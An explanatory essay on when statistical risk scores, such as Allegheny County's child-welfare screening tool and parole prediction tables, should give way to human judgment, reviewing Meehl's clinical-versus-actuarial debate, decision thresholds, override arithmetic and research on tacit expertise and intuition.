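# When AI decisions should defer to human judgment that resists quantification

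## Scores, judgment and what it means to resist quantification

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as reoffending on parole, coming to harm at home, deteriorating in an emergency department or doing badly in a job. Parole boards, child-protection agencies, hospitals and employers use these scores alongside the judgment of their staff, and sometimes the two disagree. Researchers have argued over which should prevail since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing them. The argument is hardest to settle when the human judgment rests on something that nobody has recorded, put into words or found a way to measure.

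In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a teacher or relative who suspects that a child is in danger can phone a hotline. A call screener takes the report, looks the family up in county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model in use since August 2016. The model turns hundreds of items of administrative data, such as earlier welfare reports and criminal history, into a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to "screen in" the report for investigation, and a supervisor decides. Staff make more than 80 of these screening decisions a day, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

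Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed 13 of these screeners and supervisors and watched most of them at work. The workers described one report that had a low score, although the caller had given worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The county's data didn't include the visit, so it could not affect the score, and the workers screened the report in. In another case, the score was high, apparently because the records still linked the child to a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the family. The workers set that score aside. Neither case proves the workers right, because that would require outcomes from many such cases, including less striking ones.

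The AFST score is an actuarial prediction, which combines the facts of a case by a fixed rule derived from past outcomes. Machine learning is the modern way to derive that rule. The workers used clinical judgment, which means they combined the facts informally in their heads. The term comes from psychology, but it applies to judges, caseworkers and recruiters as well as doctors. When the workers investigated a family with a low score, they made an override, which is a human decision that departs from the score's recommendation.

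Recht (2025) stresses in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's distinction concerns how someone combines the facts, not which facts they have. The worker who knew about the visiting relative had an extra fact, which a rule could in principle have used if a clerk had entered it in the database. So a successful override may show only that the worker knew more, not whether the worker or the formula is better at weighing the facts they share.

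### From a score to a decision

A prediction is not yet a decision. Somebody has to say how high the risk must be before the agency acts, and the answer depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless investigation of a family whose child is safe. Let c_FN be the cost of a false negative, here a failure to investigate when the child is in danger. If the risk is p, investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Investigating is the cheaper course when

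p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose the county regards a missed case as four times as bad as a needless investigation. The threshold for investigating is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Count each needless investigation as one unit of harm and each missed case as four. If 100 children each have a 25 percent risk, investigating all of them means 75 needless investigations, or 75 units of harm. Investigating none leaves 25 children in danger, or 25 × 4 = 100 units, so the county should investigate. For 100 children at 15 percent risk, the totals are 85 and 60, so it should not.

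A cut-off also implies a ratio between how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. An agency that uses a cut-off likewise commits itself to a ratio, and so does a researcher who grades a model by the share of cases it gets right, because accuracy counts both mistakes as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

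The rule works only if the predictions are calibrated, which means, as *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) explains, that 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk must go on to have the outcome. The number must also be a probability, and the AFST score is not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the tool sorts predicted probabilities into twenty bands, so a score of 18 is a high rank, not a 90 percent chance of the outcome. The county labels reports "mandatory screen-in" when the predicted risk of removal from the home reaches band 18, and a screener then needs a supervisor's approval to screen them out. That cut-off is a policy, and setting it required a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, which past data alone could not supply.

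Researchers often grade a model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random person who will have the outcome above a random person who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not measure the consequences of mistakes, so an agency cannot use it to set the threshold or rely on it alone to decide whether to use the model.

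The threshold also determines when a worker's extra knowledge matters. Suppose the model puts a child's risk at 5 percent and the threshold is 20 percent. If the phone call raises a reasonable estimate to 12 percent, the worker has a better prediction but should still follow the model's recommendation. If the call raises it to 40 percent, the right action changes. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves more generally that a human's information has no value for a decision if nothing they might know would make a different action better, however much the information improves the forecast.

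### Five meanings of "resists quantification"

The relative's visit resisted quantification only because nobody had entered it in a database. People also say "resist quantification" to mean at least four other things, and more data would help with only some of them.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) use the term "unobservables" for features that may influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Recording more information can still leave out details that people use. In 2018, Allegheny County responded to workers' requests by adding the type of allegation to its model's inputs. But the types are broad, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse", and Kawakami and colleagues found that workers still relied on details of the call that no category captured.

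A deeper limit to this cure is that the missing information can differ from person to person. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study of children. Hundreds of researchers had already used the study's data to predict, among other things, the children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey responses gathered by age 9. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. One girl, Lola, did much better than predicted. An elderly neighbor had looked after her before school each day, and her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better school. A survey could have asked about this help, but what mattered differed from child to child, and the interviews turned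 up no short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions much overall.

Asking more questions about each person does not always make a model's predictions more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues split a model's expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for such a group and the group's true average. Adding cases reduces only the learning error. Asking more questions per case reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions there would be 2^12,942 combinations, and the researchers had only 2,121 children to learn from.

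Another difficulty is that experts cannot always put their knowledge into words. A triage nurse may judge that a patient with unremarkable vital signs is seriously ill and be unable to say why. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A model may still acquire it, because it can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts, from short stories to patents, for which they knew what editors, juries or readers had preferred. Some models used only explicit criteria, which a program can check or a person can write out. Others also learned directly from the texts and the preferences, and these predicted better in every field. Explicit criteria accounted for at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but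 for as little as 61 percent in a group of fields that included creative writing and peer review.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, only that they ruled out several other explanations. Their models could also learn from the whole text, an advantage that a triage model lacks. If the hospital's system receives only age, pulse and temperature, it has no information about the patient's color and manner. More data could therefore resolve the nurse's difficulty, but only if the data includes whatever she is responding to in some form, perhaps as video or as her own rating.

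Sometimes a relevant fact is on file and easy to state, but too rare for past cases to be a guide. Suppose a parole applicant with a long record of burglary has since lost the use of his legs. The board can see that this matters, but a statistical rule can give it the proper weight only if enough earlier applicants were in the same position, and there may have been none. Meehl called this a broken-leg case. Collecting more cases helps slowly, but it can't help when the combination of circumstances is unique.

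Rarity is a problem for people too. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, observed in 1952 that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be as useless as a table of them. The board in the example gets around this by reasoning about causes, such as a burglar's need to climb. Some failures of prediction, though, leave nothing for a person to notice. Charles, another child in the Lundberg interviews, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, for a term in which he took his online classes in the basement and often played video games. That term came years after the survey data ended, and a caseworker who met him at age 9 would not have foreseen it either.

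Other decisions have an aim that has no good measure. A hospital choosing among applicants wants good doctors, but there is no consensus on what a good doctor is. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on medical selection, calls this difficulty by its older name, "the criterion problem". Employers therefore often train models on supervisors' ratings. Such a rating is a proxy outcome, the recorded event that a model predicts in place of what the decision is meant to achieve. The AFST also predicts a proxy outcome. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) described the tool as predicting foster care placement. The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm, but a child can suffer harm without entering foster care.

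More supervisors' ratings would not solve this problem, because they would measure the same proxy. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend a thought experiment called the "oracle test", which they credit to Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. One imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries would remain. Any that remain are problems with the target, and only a better measure of the aim could remove them. Hiring data also suffer from selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for people who were treated a certain way. Employers see outcomes only for the applicants they hired, just as courts see them only for the defendants they released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is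 supposed to improve. To learn how the rejected applicants would have done, an employer would have to hire some of them.

Finally, people may mean that the values at stake cannot be measured on one scale. Hotline workers must choose whether to err on the side of a child's safety or of keeping a family together. The threshold formula only works if the harms of both errors are measured in the same unit. Some philosophers hold that values like these are incommensurable. If they are right, no such unit exists, and more data would not supply one. Any cut-off still implies a ratio between the two harms, as with the biopsy, but that ratio only describes the choice the agency made, so the agency can't use it to decide what it ought to do.

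A related argument is that a person being judged is owed consideration as an individual. A prisoner before a parole board might accept that the score is accurate and still object to a decision made without anyone hearing him out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a paper on bail, recognizes this as a moral reason for discretion, separate from whether judges predict better than rules. More data cannot meet this objection because it isn't about missing information. In practice, people mix this objection with complaints that are about missing information. In a survey reported in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), respondents wanted human judgment to take account of individual circumstances, but one of them defended it in prison sentencing because staff may have personal insight into who will reoffend. That claim is about unrecorded facts and could be tested against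 outcomes.

Three positions on when a score should give way to human judgment draw on these meanings. The first is that a formula combines recorded facts at least as well as a person does, so people should override it only where their past overrides have improved on its results. The second is that experienced people perceive things that no record contains and that they cannot fully explain, so a system should defer to them where their experience has given them real skill. The third is that some decisions are not predictions, so even a perfectly accurate score would not settle what to do or who should decide.

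## The case for letting the formula decide

The case for trusting a formula over a person began with parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which facts about a prisoner correlated with success or failure after release. He chose 21, including the type of crime, the man's age, his work record and his father's nationality. A man's score was the number of these facts in his favor. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men who scored 16 or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

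In his 1928 report, Burgess compared this table with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht and Meehl's 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length, both give hit rates for two psychiatrists. The two accounts match on the psychiatrists but differ on the table.

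| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's table, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess's table, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |

Recht's figures use a cut-off of ten points. Meehl's may use a lower one, which would label fewer men as likely violators and be right about a larger share of them, but would also leave more violators among the men expected to succeed. On Recht's figures, the table did at least as well as either psychiatrist at predicting both success and failure. On Meehl's, it was slightly worse at predicting success and much better at predicting failure. The psychiatrists had the advantage of being able to call a hard case uncertain, while the table classified everyone.

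Burgess also had the advantage of testing the table on men whose outcomes he already knew, which can make a formula look more accurate than it will be on new cases. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) argue that the effect was negligible here because Burgess had 3,000 cases and did not try to fine-tune the weights.

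### Meehl's question

Meehl generalized this kind of contest by asking whether a person or a formula, given the same facts, predicts better over many cases. He limited the question to decisions with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee will reoffend, and left open-ended questions to clinicians. He put no limit on the kind of facts a formula could use. An interviewer's impression can go into an equation as easily as a test score, once somebody has rated it.

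A 1941 study by Wittman shows how much the accuracy of a prediction can depend on the way information is combined alone. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were impressions that psychiatrists ordinarily form, such as whether a patient's character was "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52 percent. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Across all 343 patients, they were roughly 81 and 45 percent.

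Meehl found between 16 and 20 such comparisons by 1954, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, and a critic soon showed that the exception should have counted as a tie. But nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, and Meehl thought it too early to generalize far beyond those outcomes.

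### What later comparisons found

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with people at predicting health and human behavior, from diagnoses to business failures. They left out any study in which the formula had information that the people lacked, and in most of the studies the people had extra information. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate, regardless of the task or the people's experience.

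In a 1943 study, counselors with extra information predicted college grades no more accurately than a clerk did. The clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen from their high-school rank and one aptitude test. The counselors had those two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form each student had filled out, and an interview. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, while the clerk's correlated 0.45 and 0.70.

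How often formulas were "substantially better" depends on the threshold. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a clear win if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the clinicians and 64 were about even. (Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, half the gap in Grove and Meehl's example.) The count changed with the method of analysis, so the 2000 paper reports ranges. Formulas clearly won in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. The count of 64 to 8 matches the end of each range that most favors formulas. At the other end, formulas still won about twice as often as clinicians.

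Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2006 meta-analysis. Across the 48 comparisons in their strictest sample, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that 52 percent of those comparisons favored statistics, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favored clinicians.

A large share of the comparisons are near-ties, so formulas do not usually beat experts by a wide margin. Defenders of formulas still count the ties in the formulas' favor, because a formula is normally cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl also looked for a field or profession in which clinicians did reliably better, and found nothing that the eight exceptions had in common.

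Bishop and Trout claim in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* that, for problems of social prediction, a statistical rule is at least as reliable as a human expert with the same evidence, and typically more reliable. They call this the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling".

On crime, however, the older studies deserve less trust than their number suggests. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine earlier reviews that had all concluded that structured risk assessments beat unaided judgment, though none had directly compared the two. Of the 46 underlying studies of human judgment, two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many did not collect predictions. Researchers instead treated a decision to release somebody as a forecast that the person was safe,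 although officials also release people for other reasons.

Several of the same researchers then reviewed only studies that had tested tools and unaided judgment against each other (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*). They registered their plan in advance and found 31 studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies. This is better evidence than Burgess's or most of what followed it, but it does not isolate Meehl's question about combining facts. A risk assessment tool also specifies which facts to look for and how to rate them, so some of its advantage may come from better facts.

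Medicine has at least one clear exception. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care and found that physicians distinguished those who would die from those who would survive more accurately than scoring systems did. This result does not contradict the Golden Rule, which assumes that the physician and the formula have the same evidence, because a physician at the bedside can see things that are not in the scoring system's data. It shows that the rule's condition can fail where the stakes are high.

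### Why formulas do well

One reason to let a formula decide is that it is consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality questionnaire whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the questionnaire scores, then compared the equations' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to. It used the clinician's own weights, good or bad, but applied them the same way every time. The gain is small, but Grove and Meehl note that researchers have found it again in 15 studies.

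People also have trouble choosing how much weight to give each fact. Meehl compared this to asking a supermarket clerk to look over a full cart and guess the total, which nobody would do. But a formula doesn't need very good weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can do remarkably well by giving every fact the same weight, as Burgess did.

Different sensible weights put people in nearly the same order. Suppose two facts about each person, measured on the same scale, correlate 0.5 with each other, and the best possible formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. That formula's scores correlate 0.98 with a plain sum of the two facts. If the best formula's scores correlate 0.50 with the outcome, the plain sum's correlate 0.49. Because the plain sum loses so little accuracy, a person who applies good weights unevenly can easily do worse than someone who adds up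 points.

In the pooled studies, formulas with statistically fitted weights still did better than those with equal weights. Equal weights are mainly useful when an agency borrows a formula from elsewhere, because weights fitted closely to one clinic's patients may suit another's badly. Grove and Meehl argue that equal weights will usually work better in that case.

Experts often say that they work out why a particular person behaves as he does and predict from that, rather than weighing facts. Grove and Meehl answer that predicting from causes requires a well-supported theory, access to the facts the theory needs, and accurate ways to measure them. No social science, they argue, has any of these. A formula needs no such theory because it is based on past outcomes, which already reflect the effects of illness, luck and bad company. Its probabilities are therefore as uncertain as experience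 shows they should be.

The evidence is mixed on whether practice closes the gap between people and formulas. In another study, Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 judgments, and they still did not come close to a formula that added up four scores with equal weights. Viljoen and colleagues describe two more recent experiments on predicting reoffending. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In 2020 Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback, which parole officers and clinicians seldom get, and the tools did significantly better than the people.

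### Does the yardstick decide the winner?

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. Call a person's recorded facts x. Let n_x be the number of people who share those facts, out of N people in all, and let q_x be the proportion of them who go on to have the outcome. Everyone with the same facts gets the same prediction, p_x. A scoring rule S(p, y) grades each prediction p against what happened, with y = 1 if the outcome occurred and y = 0 if it did not. Grouping people by their facts, the average score is the sum, over all the groups, of

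(n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p_x, 0)].

Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, which otherwise contains only the outcome rate q_x and the scoring rule. So once somebody has chosen the rule, the best prediction for a person depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same recorded facts.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. If 20 men have identical records and six will reoffend, predicting 30 percent for each gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and no other single number does better. Suppose an expert instead gives ten of the men 10 percent and the other ten 50 percent, based on impressions unrelated to who reoffends, and three men in each group reoffend. Her predictions still average 30 percent, but her score worsens to 0.25.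 The 0.04 increase equals the variance of her predictions and comes from treating like cases differently for no good reason.

The result would change if her impressions picked up something real. Suppose one man reoffends in the group she rated at 10 percent and five in the group she rated at 50 percent. Her score is then 0.17, which is better than any formula could achieve from the records alone. The derivation does not rule this out, because she is using information that the records lack.

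The derivation also doesn't guarantee that an agency's actual formula is any good. The formula has to estimate outcome rates from the past, and the estimates can be poor if few earlier people had the same facts or if the population has changed since. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. But Grove and Meehl argue that a clinician's habits also come from past experience and can go out of date in the same way.

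Recht's larger complaint is that the comparison is rigged. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, a statistical method is bound to win, since it is designed to maximize that average. He calls this "metrical determinism".

The logic is sound, but it can't explain all the evidence. It applies when the people and the formula have the same information, and in most of the pooled studies the people had more. They could have outperformed the formula on the same measure, but they rarely did.

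Averages also matter to someone who faces a decision only once. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has a live round in one of its six chambers, and the other has live rounds in five. Hardly anyone would say that the odds are irrelevant because the prisoner plays only once.

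Recht's argument about what goes into the score is stronger. A judge or family doctor may be pursuing a benefit that no one records, in which case the formula that best predicts a proxy outcome could be the wrong one to follow.

### Broken legs and the cost of exceptions

In Meehl's original broken-leg case, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking with 84 percent would be absurd. Grove and Meehl concede that this is a serious problem for formulas. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

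They answer that few exceptions in practice are as clear as a broken leg. Anyone can see a hip cast and understand what it prevents. A parole board that makes an exception because a prisoner seems truly sorry may be wrong about the remorse, and also about whether remorse makes reoffending less likely. Meehl therefore wanted exceptions tested the same way as formulas. If a clinician says that a case is different, somebody should check how often the clinician has been right when saying so before. If that record is worse than the formula's, the clinician should defer to the formula. This is why Meehl's book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word," from which Recht took his title.

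This test is demanding. For example, suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and an expert overrides 100 of the 1,000. Each override corrects a mistake if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right.

| Formula wrong, out of 100 overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 76% |
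| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 82% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when the formula was wrong in more than half of them. The first row shows the result of overriding cases at random, since the formula is wrong in 20 percent of cases overall. An expert who finds 30 mistakes in 100 overrides spots the formula's errors at one and a half times the rate of chance. She can truthfully describe many mistakes she caught, but her overrides still lower accuracy from 80 percent to 76.

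The break-even point moves when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that at the child-welfare hotline, a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation. A screener overrides 100 recommendations not to investigate, and 30 of the children turn out to be in danger. The overrides avoid 30 × 4 = 120 units of harm and cause 70, so they are worth making, although the formula was right about most of the families. Overrides of this kind break even when 20 percent of the children are in danger, which is also the threshold for investigating. When the screener instead closes reports that the formula would have investigated, the child has to be safe in more than 80 percent of them for the overrides to be worth making. An audit that only counts how often overrides were right would not show this difference.

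Grove and Meehl thought that existing studies were already evidence against letting clinicians override formulas. Clinicians and formulas are equally accurate when they agree. If clinicians were usually right when the two disagreed, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. But Grove and Meehl admitted that a clinician who disagrees with the formula may have noticed something special about the case, or may have weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Some good exceptions could be mixed in with a larger number of careless ones, in which case telling clinicians never to make exceptions might reduce their accuracy further. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and recommended that clinicians make exceptions only in clear-cut cases.

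Meehl's book describes one early test of people who had seen the formula's answer. A researcher named Melton had 14 counselors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. When counselors knew the statistical prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only of borderline significance. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counselors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

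Overrides are harder to audit in parole than in college grades, because researchers have to estimate how the men a board kept in prison would have behaved outside. This is known as the selective labels problem.

An agency that distrusts overrides can still use what its staff notice. Staff can record their impressions as a rating, which the agency adds to the formula with whatever weight past cases support. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of 34 studies with 33,657 patients, offers some support for this. Surgeons' gut feelings distinguished well between patients who would die and those who would survive, but the surgeons consistently overestimated the risk. Scoring tools generally did better than the surgeons, and tools that combined the two did best. This method works for impressions that surgeons can rate in every patient, but not for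 a rare fact such as a broken leg.

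## The case for expertise that cannot be written down

If a surgeon rates a gut feeling on a scale, a formula can use the rating. But much of what experienced people know is never rated, either because it matters in too few cases or because they act on it without knowing what they noticed. Defenders of expertise argue that a decision system should defer to these people wherever experience has made them skilled. To make that case, they have to show that people can have skills they can't describe, and that an agency can tell such people from those who are merely confident.

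### Knowing more than one can tell

*The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to say how they keep their balance. Polanyi argues that people can describe what they are attending to, but they also rely on many things they are not attending to. A triage nurse who sees that a patient is gravely ill is attending to the illness and relying on his color, breathing and posture to see it, so she may be unable to list those signs. If she turned her whole attention to his posture, on Polanyi's account it would lose its meaning for her.

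*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes how people reach this point in five stages: novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) explains in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* that an instructor starts the novice off with features a beginner can recognize out of context. A new triage nurse might learn to act on any pulse above a certain number. Once competent, she recognizes patterns that recur in real patients. A proficient nurse takes in the whole situation and sees which parts matter, but still uses maxims to decide what to do. An expert responds without maxims, and at the stage of mastery she does so with hardly any conscious effort.

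If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a rule book records how beginners work, and an expert who has to justify every decision by the rules may do worse. But the brothers based their stages on descriptions of people learning skills, so the model is evidence about how expertise develops and doesn't show how often experts are right.

### Cue, pattern and mental test

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders choose between options under time pressure. One chief told him that he didn't make decisions at all and just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025). For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders about difficult, unusual fires, expecting to find that they weighed two options against each other. The researchers found signs of such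 a comparison in fewer than 12 percent of the 156 decision points they examined. In more than 80 percent, the commander had recognized a familiar type of situation and known what to do in it.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A cue, such as a sign that a floor is weakening, brings to mind a pattern and an action that goes with it. The commander imagines carrying out the action. If he thinks it would work, he does it. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan to fix it. He turns to the next most plausible action only if he can't.

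The interviews show how commanders remember deciding, which may not be how they decided, and the study did not compare their decisions with a formula's. A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care is better evidence of skill, because blood tests provided a check. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers then discussed particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned the cues into a training program.

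Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses raised false alarms, so the study can't show how accurate they were overall. It still suggests that people can have a real skill without being able to explain it. But it weakens the claim that such skill can never be written down, since patient interviewing got much of it onto paper.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition goes right. After several years of discussion, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick,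 clear feedback.

A fire commander's unease is worth attention because a burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. A stock probably gives no public sign that its price will rise, because traders would already have acted on it. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players, for example, can develop real skill even though good bets often lose.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

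The two conditions help explain why formulas did so well in the studies that followed Meehl's book. Most of those tasks involved weak cues, and formulas are better than people at finding weak cues and applying them consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that the studies have not shown clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues when they have enough experience and rapid feedback.

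An experienced clinician who meets the conditions can predict better than a novice and still do worse than a simple equation. To justify deferring to her, an agency needs reason to think she has both skill and information about the outcome that the score lacks.

### Four jobs

Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be used to compare the jobs in which scores now compete with judgment, including work on parole boards and child-protection hotlines, which their paper does not discuss.

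A triage nurse has a good chance of developing real skill because serious illness often has visible signs, she sees many patients, and she finds out within hours if someone collapses in the waiting room. But her feedback is worse than a neonatal nurse's, because she passes most patients to other staff and may never hear the diagnosis. She could be good at spotting who will get worse in the next hour and poor at judging who will need intensive care next week. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found nurses and physicians expert at some of their tasks but not others.

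Parole boards learn under much worse conditions. Whether a man reoffends depends partly on work, friends and luck after his release, which nobody can see at a hearing. The outcome may take years to appear, and the board never learns how the men it kept in prison would have done. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would stay out of trouble if released, and a board member picks 50 of the 100 by tossing a coin. About 35 of those 50 will succeed, a rate of 70 percent. Unless she knows how the other 50 would have done, she can't tell that her choices added nothing. Shanteau's review put court judges, who face similar problems, among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience.

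Screeners at a child-protection hotline get a lot of practice, and some features of a call may be valid cues. But a screener who closes a report will probably hear about the family again only if somebody else calls. If she sends the report on, another worker makes the visit, and she learns the result only if the agency tells her. Even then the result may mislead her, because an investigator who knows she was worried may look harder and find more. This is a reason to distrust a screener's intuition about a caller's voice, but not to ignore what the caller reports. The Allegheny workers who knew about the visiting relative did not need trained intuition to see that the model lacked a relevant fact.

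Recruiters have the weakest claim to skilled intuition. An interview is a small and unusual sample of how someone behaves, and recruiters get no feedback on the applicants they reject. Reports on the people hired arrive months later and may depend as much on the manager as on the recruit. Shanteau also listed personnel selectors among the poor performers.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman had done similar work in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army using field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well the man would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even so, his feeling that he understood each new candidate stayed just as strong, which he called the illusion of validity.

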